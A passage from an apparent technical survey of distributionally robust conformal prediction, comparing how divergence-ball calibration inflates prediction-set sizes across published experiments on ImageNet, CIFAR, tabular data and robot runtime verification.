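| Measure | 1% random labels | 5% random labels | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 20 | 4 | none |
| Chi-squared | 1.8 | 0.23 | none |
| KL | 0.21 | 0.067 | none |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.103 |
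| Total variation | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.1 |

Under the chi-squared and KL divergences, the inflated level never reaches one, but when 5% of labels are random, the prediction sets become nearly useless at radii that otherwise look modest.

Real label errors are frequent enough for this to matter. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) found that about 12% of the original ImageNet validation labels are incorrect and that 3.8% of the images show no object from any ImageNet class. Errors also concentrate among the images that models find hard, where inflated thresholds lie. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, about half of them from ImageNet. Among the images that could be matched to an earlier re-annotation, annotators had rejected every proposed class for 39%, compared with 6% for ImageNet's validation set as a whole.

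Real label errors are not random, though. If 12% of ImageNet labels were random, the ordinary 90% sets would have to hold at least 167 labels under the bound, but Penso and colleagues measured fewer than four. A wrong label is probably often a similar class or another object in the picture, to which the classifier still gives some probability. The bound therefore fits clerical mistakes, misaligned files and labels randomised to protect privacy better than it fits disagreements among ordinary annotators.

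When the label noise is random and its rate is known, a user can correct for it by solving the mixture equation for the coverage of correct labels and reading the threshold from the resulting curve. On ImageNet, this brought set size back down from 501 labels to 3.6. A version with a coverage guarantee adds a safety margin to the level, but an inflated level can leave too little room below 100% for that margin. With 25,000 points and 10% noise, the margin is 0.016, while a level of 99.15% leaves only 0.0085. Even with 1% noise, Penso and colleagues' formula requires about 60,000 points at that level and about three billion at the KL level of 99.996%.

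Correctly labeled images can also enlarge prediction sets when the classifier is confidently wrong. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) shows a CIFAR-100 image for which a network had 0.998 confidence in its top label but ranked the true label 27th, so the true label's probability was at most about 0.00008. If that image set the threshold, every prediction set would include all labels with a probability above 0.00008.

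### Measured sizes at rising levels

Since a divergence ball changes only the level, any experiment that reports set size at several coverage levels also measures the cost of robustness. Akhavan Attar and colleagues give such figures for CIFAR-100, using a score that adds up the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to the label in question. The radii in the next table are calculations for a 90% target:

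| Level | Average labels (of 100) | Chi-squared radius | KL radius | Total variation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| 97.5% | 13.3 | 0.23 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 99% | 25.8 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Halving the miss rate roughly doubles the set size. Which score gives the smallest sets can also depend on the coverage level. A rival score, SAPS, gave smaller sets at 90% (2.9 labels) but larger ones at 99% (29.8). Multiplying SAPS by a measure of how familiar the input is to the network left the 90% sets unchanged and cut the 99% sets to 22.9. A user who plans to calibrate at an inflated level should therefore compare scores at that level, not at the target.

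Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, provide pairs of coverage and size that reach further into the tail. Their guarantee concerns input perturbations, meaning any change to an image of at most a given Euclidean length r, and not distributions in a divergence ball. It nevertheless works by raising the level. The method adds random Gaussian noise to each input once and then calibrates at a level that rises with r. Their ImageNet results, for a ResNet classifier with a 90% target and coverage measured on unperturbed images, were:

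| Coverage | Average labels (of 1,000) | Sets with at most 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 92.1% | 14 | 63% |
| 95.1% | 24 | 50% |
| 97.9% | 58 | 34% |
| 98.9% | 98 | 25% |
| 99.8% | 275 | 12% |

Up to 98.9% coverage, the average set size multiplied by the miss rate stays between 1.1 and 1.2, so size is roughly inversely proportional to the miss rate. In this range, the robust set is roughly α/m times as large as the ordinary one. For the half-population shift, that would double the set under the likelihood-ratio bound and make it about 12 times as large under chi-squared. Set size grows steeply but without a sudden jump, which supports the view that ImageNet's label errors do not act like random labels.

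On CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.25, the average set size rose from 2.2 labels at 93.6% coverage to 4.2 at 99.0%. Doubling the noise, which blurs the images and weakens the classifier, changed the score distribution and raised the average set size at the same 99.0% level to 5.3.

At the next radius, the CIFAR-10 sets jumped from 4.2 labels to all 10 because there were too few calibration points. The method needed a level of 99.7%, which takes about 350 points, but a tenth of the 2,048 test images gives only 205. Zargarbashi and colleagues remark that the size of the calibration set does not affect the final performance, but in this row it accounts for the whole jump. Sets can thus suddenly grow to the full label space because of too few calibration points or because of the scores themselves. A user can tell which by checking whether there are at least β/(1−β) calibration points.

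## Measured sizes of robust and standard prediction sets

In experiments on shifted data, Cauchois and colleagues found that divergence-robust calibration produced sets hardly larger than standard ones on three image benchmarks, while Ai and Ren found that the same method often returned intervals of infinite length. Both results are probably right, because the two teams chose the divergence radius in very different ways.

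Methods that threshold the same score differ only in the threshold, and raising it can only add labels to a prediction set. A difference in set size between two such methods therefore reflects a difference in coverage, and is hard to interpret without knowing the coverage of both.

### Nine tabular datasets at a radius of 0.01

Cauchois and colleagues used nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository. In each of 50 repetitions, they split the data into equal thirds for training, calibration and testing, fitted a random forest, and used the absolute error as the score, with a target of 95% coverage. To create a shift, they gave exponentially more weight to test rows further along the direction in which the inputs vary most. They tried several strengths of this tilt in both directions. Coverage of the standard intervals often fell below 95% even when the tilt was small, and sometimes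 far below.

The robust intervals used a chi-squared ball of radius 0.01, roughly the median divergence of the shifts in the experiment. This ball is so small that, if the test data come from one part of the calibration population, it contains their distribution only when that part makes up at least 99% of the whole.

With this radius, average coverage was consistently above 95% on five datasets, while the ordinary method did not achieve this on any of them. Cauchois and colleagues put the divergence at 0.03 for abalone, 0.02 for delta ailerons, 0.04 for kinematics, 0.05 for puma and 3.65 for airfoil. They describe these values as roughly in the expected range, but the airfoil value is clearly outside it. If the true divergence is 3.65, a threshold built for a divergence of 0.01 guarantees only 63% coverage.

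The airfoil intervals kept their coverage despite the shift, most likely because the tilt changed the inputs a lot but the distribution of errors only a little. The other four datasets had larger shifts than the first four, and the paper names only ailerons among them as keeping coverage. The divergence between input distributions was therefore a poor predictor of which datasets would lose coverage.

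The paper plots coverage for this experiment but not interval length, which can be calculated from the level if one assumes a shape for the errors. At a 95% target, a chi-squared radius of 0.01 gives a level of 96.8%, or 97.3% if the code follows the paper's closed formula with its extra factor of 2. At 96.8%, the calculated robust interval is 9% longer than the ordinary one for Gaussian errors, 15% longer for exponential errors and 24% longer for a power law of index 2. These calculations suggest that the protection added little length because the radius was small. The experimenters could pick a suitable small radius because they knew the shifts in advance.

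### New test sets for old image benchmarks

The image experiments are a harder test because nobody designed the shift. The test data are the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set mentioned at the start and similar new versions of MNIST and ImageNet. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on 70% of each original dataset, calibrated on the remaining 30%, and tested on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, 50,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for ImageNet. The score was the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. The target coverage was 95% for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 90% for ImageNet. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

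They estimated the radius using only the original data, not the new test sets. To do this, they again searched for difficult regions, trying three search methods.

The coverage of the ordinary sets fell to 88% on CIFAR-10, as already mentioned, and to 80% on ImageNet. The robust sets had higher coverage under all three ways of estimating the radius. Cauchois and colleagues call the agreement between the three notable, since each assumes a structure that the real shift is unlikely to have. They report that the robust sets were "not substantially larger" than the ordinary ones, which they find somewhat surprising given the number of ImageNet classes. They give the sizes only in plots.

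The coverage figures give a lower bound on the size of the shift. On ImageNet the miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, which requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.111. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5% to 12%, which requires at least 0.103. A divergence ball that contains the shift therefore needs a calibration level of at least 96.3% on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10.

By the rule of thumb from the previous section, that ImageNet sets grow roughly in inverse proportion to the miss rate, sets at 96.3% would hold about 2.7 times as many labels as sets at 90%. This seems to conflict with the paper's description of the increase as insubstantial, but two things could explain the difference. First, restoring coverage may take a smaller radius than containing the shift. If the new test set makes every high score twice as common, a level of 95% is enough, which corresponds to a radius of 0.053,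 about half the smallest possible divergence of the shift, and to sets about twice as large as at 90%. Second, the paper may be judging the increase relative to the label space. An increase from three labels to seven looks small on an axis that covers hundreds, and for many uses it is small.

Coverage also differed in this comparison. The ordinary ImageNet sets were smaller partly because they left out the correct label for one image in five. Any method that restores 90% coverage with this score has to return larger sets, so some of the increase comes from restoring coverage and not from the divergence ball.

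### Simulated intervals of infinite length

Ai and Ren compared five methods on simulated data with 50 input variables, ten of which affect the outcome, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They targeted 90% coverage and used 2,000 training points, half to fit a linear model by Lasso regression and half for calibration. In the test data, the means of two inputs shifted by η, one up and one down, with η equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8. Outcomes at least 1.86 away from their true mean were also 1.59 times as likely as in the training data, and all others were 0.96 times as likely.

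The second change has a KL divergence of about 0.01. In Ai and Ren's method, the KL ball of radius ρ has to cover only this change, and they tried values of ρ from 0.005 to 0.025. The method of Cauchois and colleagues (RCP) has to protect against both changes, so Ai and Ren set its radius to ρ plus an estimate of the KL divergence between the two input distributions.

Over 100 runs, average coverage fell below 90% for both the ordinary method and a method that only reweights. Ai and Ren's method averaged almost exactly 90% at ρ = 0.01 and stayed close to that target at the other radii. RCP was far too conservative and often returned infinite intervals, which the plots show as length 17 because that exceeds every finite length in the experiment.

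The intervals are infinite when the KL radius exceeds its ceiling, which is 0.367 for 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target. For these input distributions the KL divergence is η², so the three shifts have divergences of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. All figures in the next table, including the interval lengths, are calculated rather than measured. The calculation adds ρ = 0.01 to each divergence and assumes that the Lasso model recovers the true coefficients.

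| Input shift η | Joint KL radius | Level | Length with unlimited calibration data | Length with 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 94.9% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 99.70% | 5.9 | about 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 99.994% | 8.0 | infinite |

For comparison, the ordinary interval has length 3.3 and covers 86% of the shifted data, and an interval of length 3.7 covers 90%. At η = 0.8, the joint method would need about 17,000 calibration points to return a finite interval. At η = 0.5, it should return a finite interval ending at the second-largest calibration score, but only if the estimate of the input divergence is accurate. An estimate of 0.36 instead of 0.25 puts the radius above the ceiling. Ai and Ren estimated the divergence with a random forest trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs in 50 dimensions, so errors of that size would not be surprising.

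Plotting infinity as 17 makes the average lengths hard to interpret. An average of 11 could come from runs that all returned an interval of length 11, or from runs split about evenly between intervals of length 6 and infinite ones. Plotting infinity as 30 instead would change the curve even though the results were the same. Reporting the share of infinite intervals and the average length of the finite ones would avoid the problem.

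RCP's radius is legitimate. For KL, the divergence of the joint distribution is the divergence of the inputs plus the average divergence of the outcomes given the inputs, so a user who measures shift on the raw data would arrive at this sum. But if the linear model is accurate, the change in inputs does not affect the scores, as in the simulation of Cauchois and colleagues at t = 0, and the divergence between the two score distributions is close to 0.01 for all three values of η. A ball of radius 0.01 around the score distribution would have given an interval of about 3.7. RCP's intervals are infinite because the shift is measured in 50 dimensions and then applied in full to a one-dimensional score.

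Ai and Ren's simulation shows that the method performs badly when the radius comes from the inputs. They did not test the radius that Cauchois and colleagues recommend, which comes from the calibration scores and would have been small with an accurate model, so the simulation does not show how the method performs with that radius.

The simulation also favours the winning method in one respect. Under a KL ball of radius 0.01 and a 90% target, the least favourable distribution multiplies the probability of the top 6.3% of scores by 1.59 and that of all others by 0.96. Ai and Ren's design uses the same two factors, and 6.3% of the errors exceed 1.86. The simulated change in outcomes is thus the exact worst case for the ball, which is why coverage was almost exactly 90%. A less adverse change with the same divergence would have produced overcoverage, with intervals longer than necessary.

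### Three real datasets with an 80% target

Ai and Ren also ran the five methods on three real datasets, with 100 random splits each and a coverage target of 80% instead of 90%. With 1,000 calibration points, the lower target raises the KL ceiling from 0.367 to 0.88.

The first dataset comes from the National Study of Learning Mindsets, which tested whether a short intervention helps students. Of its 10,391 students, 3,384 received the intervention. The task was to predict how the untreated students would have done if they had received it. Nobody can observe that outcome, so Ai and Ren generated outcomes from a model fitted to the real data and hid two variables to create confounding. Their method's coverage stayed near 80% for a wide range of radii, while RCP covered far more than 80% with longer intervals. Half of the treated students served as calibration data, which gives a ceiling of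 0.99, so a moderate input shift would still leave RCP with finite intervals.

The second task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with census data from New York for calibration and from South Dakota for testing. Each run used 2,000 people from each state. RCP again overcovered, and the ordinary method fell short of 80% coverage. Because there are only two possible answers, a set that contains both is trivial, and overcoverage quickly produces such sets even when the threshold is finite.

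The third dataset comes from an experiment on whether people share false headlines about COVID-19, and from its replication. Ai and Ren calibrated on the original study, with 811 participants after removing incomplete records, and tested on the 1,583 participants in the replication. The outcome was a participant's average rating of how willing they were to share a headline. Some intervals were infinite, and the plots show them with a length of 2. Because ratings are bounded, the trivial prediction set here is the full rating scale, and an average length that counted infinite intervals at the width of that scale would have been interpretable.

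Half of the 811 participants were available for calibration, which gives a KL ceiling of about 0.70. The radii for the change in outcomes went up to 0.04, so for RCP to return an infinite interval, the estimated input shift must have been at least 0.66. Keeping only about half of a population produces a KL divergence of that size. The participants in the replication may have differed that much from the original ones, or the estimate may have been too high, since it comes from a classifier trained on a few hundred people.

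The experimenters don't know the true radius in any of the three datasets, so they plot results over a range of radii. This is honest, and Ai and Ren recommend it to users who have no labelled data from the new environment. But it means that they compare a method that uses a small radius with RCP, which uses the same radius plus a large extra term, so RCP could not have produced shorter prediction sets.

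### A radius tuned by hand

Aolaritei and colleagues compared ordinary sets, chi-squared-robust sets and their own Lévy–Prokhorov sets on MNIST and ImageNet, with a 90% target and 30 random splits. The score was again the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. They shifted the test data by both adding uniform noise between −u and u to every pixel and replacing a share p of the test labels with a neighbouring label.

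In their method, the share p determines the rise in the level, and the noise determines the margin added to the threshold. In theory, the margin is u times a constant that bounds how fast the score can change with the input. That bound was very loose, so they used 2u instead, which was enough for valid coverage in every test. With this score, adding 2 to the threshold lets in every label whose probability is at least 1/7.4 of the previous minimum.

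| Labels replaced | Noise u | Level | Margin | Required probability falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 91% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 92.5% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 1 | 95% | 2 | 7.4 |

They tuned the radius of the chi-squared sets by hand for each combination of noise and label damage, because they considered the estimation procedures of Cauchois and colleagues computationally complex and too restrictive in their assumptions. Ideally, this tuning would find the smallest radius with 90% coverage, but they report that coverage was so sensitive to the radius that this was difficult in practice.

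The standard sets lost more coverage as the damage grew, while both robust methods kept theirs. On ImageNet, the two robust methods gave sets of similar size. On MNIST, the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were significantly smaller.

Since both robust methods apply a threshold to the same score, the MNIST result can't come from a better kind of set. Part of it is probably overshooting, from a hand-tuned radius that was somewhat too large. Another part may come from variation between splits. Chi-squared thresholds at very high levels vary a lot between calibration sets, whereas the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold is a lower, more stable quantile plus a constant. If size is inversely proportional to the miss rate, a method that covers 85% in one split and 95% in the next returns sets a third larger, on average, than a method that covers 90% in both. Aolaritei and colleagues observe that larger average sizes went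 with larger variation in size, particularly for some of the chi-squared results.

The replaced labels also suit total variation and not chi-squared. Suppose the wrong labels land among scores that only 0.5% of the calibration images reach, and 5% of the test images now have them. The chi-squared divergence is then at least 0.41, and a ball of that radius requires a level of 98.3%. Leaving the noise aside, a level of 94.7% restores 90% coverage, because the threshold can miss the 5% of images with wrong labels and cover slightly more of the rest. Total variation gives a level of 95%. A chi-squared radius large enough to include the shift therefore gives a level that is much too high, while a radius tuned to the right coverage is much smaller than the true divergence and no longer describes the shift.

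Both methods relied on information from the test. Aolaritei and colleagues set the Lévy–Prokhorov share to the true share of damaged labels and chose the factor of 2 because it worked. They used that factor throughout, however, while the chi-squared radius had to be retuned for every shift. The comparison is a fair account of how easy the two methods are to use when the type of damage is known, but it is much less informative about shifts of unknown type.

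The most realistic experiment by Aolaritei and colleagues used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, calibrated on familiar camera positions and tested on new ones. With the Lévy–Prokhorov parameter combinations that gave 90% coverage, the average set held about 7 labels. They found these combinations by looking at coverage on the test set, and they did not run chi-squared calibration on iWildCam. A chi-squared ball with the same threshold would return the same sets, so their size mostly reflects how many labels this classifier needs for 90% coverage on these photographs with this score. Finding that threshold without test labels is hard with either method, and Aolaritei and colleagues name automatic estimation of the two parameters as future work.

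### Sets 37% smaller than a worst-case baseline

*Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach. This figure is not a saving over divergence balls, although the paper cites Cauchois and colleagues among the sources of the worst-case approach.

Xu and colleagues work with data from several sources, such as ten road segments or ten regions with influenza records, and assume that the test data are an unknown mixture of those sources. Their baseline protects against every such mixture by taking the target quantile of the scores in each source and using the highest one as the threshold. This works because a threshold that covers every source at the target rate also covers every mixture of them. The baseline uses no divergence or radius.

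A divergence ball that contained all these mixtures would be far larger. Suppose there are ten equally common sources and the test data may come from just one of them. The likelihood ratio is then at most 10, the chi-squared divergence at most 9 and the KL divergence at most 2.3. With a 90% target, these radii give the following requirements:

| Ball that contains every mixture of ten sources | Level | Calibration points needed |
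|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 99% | 99 |
| Chi-squared, radius 9 | 99.89% | 918 |
| KL, radius 2.3 | above 99.9999999% | about 260 billion |

The baseline of Xu and colleagues therefore solves a narrower problem exactly. A divergence ball with a valid radius would have done worse than this baseline, and far worse with KL. Their 37% does not directly measure how much divergence balls enlarge prediction sets, and if anything it understates how badly a ball would have compared.

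The 37% figure also comes from comparing methods with different coverage. Xu and colleagues retrain the model with a penalty that makes the sources' score distributions more similar, and they reweight the calibration points using estimated densities of the test inputs. The coverage of the resulting sets is above or below the target by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while the baseline keeps its coverage guarantee. The averages include targets from 90% down to 10%, though few users want a set with only 10% coverage. The strength of the penalty varies by dataset and target.

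They also compared the two methods at a matched guarantee, by deriving a lower bound on their method's coverage for each test mixture and running the baseline with that bound as its target. The average reduction in set size fell to 26.9%. Their sets were smaller than the baseline's on four of the six datasets, about the same size on the Seattle traffic data, and larger on the airfoil noise data, where there were only 500 calibration points and five input variables for density estimation.

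The regularised method can shrink sets at equal coverage, which threshold methods can't do, because it changes the model and hence the score. However, its penalty also makes the model less accurate. The ordinary method always gave smaller sets than the regularised one, though with worse coverage. Applying the baseline to the regularised model did not shrink the sets either, since a worst-case threshold rises with the prediction errors.

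Xu and colleagues also measured how well various distances between the calibration and test scores predict the loss of coverage, averaged over targets, which bears on the choice of divergence. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when the two quantities always rise together and 0 when there is no such tendency.

| Dataset | Wasserstein | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
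| San Francisco traffic | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| San Bernardino traffic | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Seattle traffic | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| US influenza | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Japanese influenza | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

KL was the weakest of the three on every dataset except the last. A KL radius estimated from scores may therefore be large when coverage has barely changed, or small when coverage has dropped. Part of this weakness may come from the difficulty of estimating KL from samples, but users face the same difficulty.

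### Robots that have to predict their own safety

Engineers use divergence-robust calibration to check a running system against a formal rule, for example that a robot arm will reach its goal without leaving a safe region. Such rules can be written in a language called *signal temporal logic*. A monitor predicts the system's trajectory and uses conformal prediction to bound the prediction error. It reports that the system is safe if the rule would hold even under the largest error within that bound. Robust calibration enlarges the prediction regions, so the monitor reports safety less often and raises more false alarms.

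*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares robust and non-robust prediction regions on a simulated Franka robot arm, among other systems, with an 80% coverage target. The robust version reached the target. The non-robust version also reached it with the paper's indirect algorithms, which bound the prediction error for every elementary condition of the rule at every future step at once. These algorithms are conservative enough that they absorbed the shift. The robust correction therefore made the regions larger there without a measurable gain in coverage, although it still provides a guarantee that the non-robust version lacks. Combining several conservative steps can easily make regions larger than the target requires.

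A later paper on the same task, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), states that the number of calibration trajectories, the permitted failure rate and the size of the shift jointly restrict when the method applies, which is another form of the radius ceiling. The paper bounds the shift of whole trajectories, then works out how much of that shift reaches the quantities the monitor uses. *When Environments Shift* places its ball directly around the distribution of scores. The simulations of Ai and Ren suggest that the choice between these two approaches affects the size of the regions more than the choice of divergence does.

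### Who chose the radius, and what they knew

The experiments fall into place once the source of the radius is set beside the result:

| Experiment | Where the radius came from | Size of the robust sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchois and colleagues, nine tabular datasets | Median of the shifts in the test | Not reported; 9% to 24% longer by calculation |
| Cauchois and colleagues, image benchmarks | Difficult regions of the original data | "Not substantially larger" |
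| Ai and Ren, simulation | A range around the true value, plus the estimated input shift | Often infinite |
| Ai and Ren, real data | A range of values, plus the estimated input shift | Much larger, some infinite |
| Aolaritei and colleagues, chi-squared | Tuned on test coverage for each shift | Like Lévy–Prokhorov on ImageNet, larger on MNIST |
| Xu and colleagues, worst-case baseline | No radius; all mixtures of the sources | Larger than their own method's |

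Only the image benchmarks test the situation a user would realistically face, where the radius comes from old data and nobody designed the shift. They also give the most favourable result for divergence balls. That result is limited evidence, because the experiment covers only three datasets, and their new versions were built to resemble the old ones. The procedure does not guarantee that difficult regions of old data will be as difficult as the next environment, although they apparently were as difficult as the new test sets.

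The radii in the other experiments came from knowledge of the test data or from the full change in the inputs. Knowledge of the test data leads to smaller prediction sets than the method will give in use, and the full change in the inputs leads to larger ones. In the simulation with η = 0.8, using the full change gave an infinite interval instead of one of length 3.7.

None of the experiments reports both the average set size of each method at the same coverage on the same shifted data and the coverage each method reached with a radius chosen beforehand. Together, these results would settle the matter. For threshold methods, every team could have compared sizes at equal coverage by plotting a single curve of set size against coverage from the scores it already had. Each method is a point on that curve, and the amount by which its coverage exceeds the target is its overcoverage, which the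 user gets at the expense of larger sets.

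## When a valid but large set is still useful

The extra size of a robust set is useful only when the data distribution shifts in a way that raises the miss rate. Without a shift, the set has coverage at the inflated level β instead of 1−α, and the extra labels or length don't help the user.

Take the CIFAR-100 classifier whose set sizes Akhavan Attar and colleagues measured. A user who wants 90% coverage and picks a chi-squared radius of 0.23 gets a level of 97.5%, and the average set grows from 3.2 labels to 13.3. The calculated coverage depends on what happens next:

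| What happens after calibration | Ordinary sets | Robust sets |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 90% | 97.5% |
| High-scoring photographs become half as common | 95% | 98.8% |
| Worst shift of size 0.05 | 83% | 94% |
| Worst shift of size 0.23 | 76% | 90% |

The robust sets have the right size only in the last row. In the third row, a radius of 0.05 would have kept 90% coverage with about 7 labels instead of 13. In the first two rows, the ordinary sets already meet the target.

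Set size also grows faster as coverage rises. On unshifted data, raising coverage from 90% to 95% adds about 74 labels for every additional true label the sets capture. Going from 95% to 97.5% adds about 256, and going from 97.5% to 99% adds about 830.

### The dispute over worst-case protection

Ai and Ren, and Xu and colleagues, both consider worst-case sets too large to be informative. Ai and Ren object that a ball around the joint distribution ignores the information in unlabelled test inputs. Xu and colleagues object to the worst-case principle itself, which they say leads to "excessively large and inefficient prediction sets". They define the coverage gap as the absolute difference between coverage and target, so with a 90% target, 97.5% coverage is as bad as 82.5%. A shop that pays for every extra item on a list might accept that measure, but a hospital probably would not.

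Cauchois and colleagues worry instead that standard validation is too optimistic, because randomly splitting a dataset makes the calibration and test parts exchangeable by construction. They point to the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, on which the error rates of published models rose by 50% to 100%. They also doubt that reweighting is a general remedy, because it needs a likelihood ratio that is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and because pure input shifts are no more plausible than other shifts when hidden factors are present. In their experiments, protecting against shift had little downside.

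The slab search also gives some protection against needlessly large sets. If the scores are continuous, its threshold is close to the lowest one that meets the search's own requirement. In at least a chosen share of directions (5% in the simulation), the worst slab's coverage is at most roughly the target. The sets can still overcover badly on the data as a whole.

A divergence ball guarantees coverage only for shifts inside it, and the user picks its radius, although Xu and colleagues describe worst-case methods as guaranteeing coverage for any shifted distribution. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, a chi-squared radius of 0.05 doubles the size of the prediction sets, and a radius of 0.82 makes them eight times as large. The papers agree on the algebra, but Cauchois and colleagues mostly used small radii, while Ai and Ren used large ones with the same method.

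Whether a large set is useful also depends on which shifts to expect. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calibrated ordinary 90% sets in one setting and tested them in another. The last column shows the calculated minimum chi-squared divergence that could have moved coverage from 90% to the measured value.

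| Calibration → test | Classes | Coverage | Coverage of the weakest class | Smallest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art → photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 0.073 |
| Sketches → photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 0.058 |
| Human actions, new camera view | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 0.006 |
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 0.004 |
| Clean → corrupted images | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 0.043 |
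| Human actions, different dataset | 5 | 50.1% | 0% | 1.8 |

Coverage rose in three of the six cases, where a ball would only have made the sets larger. It fell slightly in one case, by six points in another and by 40 in the last. The shift from clip art to photographs raised coverage and the shift from clean to corrupted images lowered it, yet their divergences are similar in size, so a user who knows only the size of a shift cannot tell whether protection will be needed. A modest ball would have restored coverage on the corrupted images. In the case with the 40-point drop, a ball that contains the shift needs a level of at least 99.5%.

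The argument for accepting a large valid set is stronger when the new setting resembles the old one and an unnoticed miss has serious consequences. It is weaker when the only available radius is a large one measured on the inputs.

### How to judge a particular set

Set size is hard to interpret without coverage on the same data, and average coverage can hide poor coverage of some classes or groups. In the clip-art case, the ordinary sets held 1.56 labels on average and covered 98.1% of photographs, yet they contained the true label for fewer than one in five photographs of the weakest class. A larger radius would help that class only if it moved the threshold past that class's scores, and it would also enlarge the sets of every other class. Coverage by class, or by any group the user cares about, should be reported alongside the average.

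The share of trivial sets matters for a similar reason. A trivial set always contains the true answer, so it raises the average without informing anyone. If a share t of the sets is trivial and overall coverage is C, the other sets cover at a rate of

(C − t)/(1 − t)

With 90% coverage and 40% trivial sets, the nontrivial sets contain the true value only 83% of the time. This can happen with classifiers, whose set sizes vary by input, and with reweighted calibration, which gives infinite intervals to only some inputs.

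Ai and Ren recommend that users without labels from the new setting run the method at a sequence of radii, which takes little compute. The curve of size against radius shows where the sets start to grow quickly and the largest radius at which they are still small enough to use. For example, a user who can handle seven labels per photograph can keep the 90% guarantee on CIFAR-100 up to a chi-squared radius of about 0.05, and can then consider whether larger shifts are likely.

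Ai and Ren's guarantee for an estimated radius assumes that the estimate is independent of the calibration and test data. Choosing the radius from that curve violates this assumption if the user picks the one that gives acceptable sets on the calibration data. The user can avoid this by drawing the curve on separate data and fixing the radius before calibrating.

### What a large set does to a decision

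Many prediction sets are used to make decisions, and the cost of the decision measures a set's usefulness better than the number of labels does. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) studies a planner who chooses the option with the lowest worst-case cost over the prediction set. The paper assumes exchangeable data, so its guarantees do not cover distribution shift. However, its cost formulas work for any threshold, and a divergence ball changes only the threshold.

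Let q be the threshold and L the sensitivity of the decision, meaning how much its cost can change per unit of score, including the cost of keeping within constraints. If the true outcome lies in the set, then

0 ≤ worst-case cost − cost with perfect foresight ≤ 2qL

The result requires convex costs and constraints and a score that behaves like a distance. Under chi-squared with Gaussian errors, the half-population shift requires a threshold 1.6 times as high, which raises the bound by the same factor if L does not change. L can also rise, because it is the largest sensitivity over the set.

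They also derive how fast the best objective value worsens as coverage rises, when only the objective is uncertain. The rate is k divided by the density of scores at the threshold, where k is how much the objective worsens per unit of threshold at the best decision. Scores are sparse in the tail, so the last points of coverage worsen the objective most. A larger radius worsens it by about k times the rise in the threshold. At a 90% target and a level near one, each extra 0.1 of KL radius therefore adds about kσ for exponential errors of scale σ, and k times about 65% of the current threshold for a power law of index 2. The planner can soften this somewhat by switching to options that depend less on the forecast as the set widens, so k never rises as the threshold grows.

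Set size mattered very differently in two of the experiments. In one, a planner chooses items of uncertain value within a budget. With sets centred on a forecast, raising the level from 60% to 95% did not reduce the total value, which was 1,308 at 60% and 1,310 at 95%, against 1,311 for a planner who trusted the forecast and used no set. Sets built from the overall spread of past values, ignoring the forecast, were valid, with coverage close to the requested rate, but they were useless to the planner, whose best worst-case choice was to buy nothing, even at 60%.

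The other experiment used sales data from the online grocer Dingdong Maicai to plan a week of deliveries for 500 combinations of store and product. To imitate a change in demand, Zhao, Jiang and Qi multiplied each day's actual demand by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4. At a 90% level, the best conformal sets cut costs by 7.7% compared with relying on the forecast alone, and by 27% compared with sets that ignored the forecast. Sets that bounded the total error over the week led to the lowest costs at every level, while sets that bounded each day separately became increasingly conservative as the level rose. Sets with daily bounds are therefore probably a poor choice for a user who plans to inflate the level.

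A wider set does no harm as long as every answer in it calls for the same action. If k of the n calibration scores are below the lowest score among the answers that would change the action, the robust threshold stays below that lowest score as long as β is at most k/(n+1). The two-outcome equation converts the level k/(n+1) into the largest radius at which the action stays the same.

In the example with 19 calibration photographs, the new photograph's scores were 0.45 for dog, 0.75 for wolf, 0.85 for fox and 0.95 for cat. Suppose a hen-house door must close for a dog, a wolf or a fox and may stay open for a cat. All 19 calibration scores lie below 0.95, so the set excludes cat and the door closes at any level up to 19/20. That level corresponds to a radius of 0.05 under total variation, 0.053 under chi-squared and 0.021 under KL. The set has grown to three of the four labels but is still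 as useful for this decision as a single label. A ranger who must go out for a wolf but not for a dog can't decide even from the ordinary set, because it contains both.

This radius describes one photograph, but the coverage guarantee is for a radius fixed in advance and averages over photographs. The share of photographs with a settled decision at each radius is therefore a more reliable summary.

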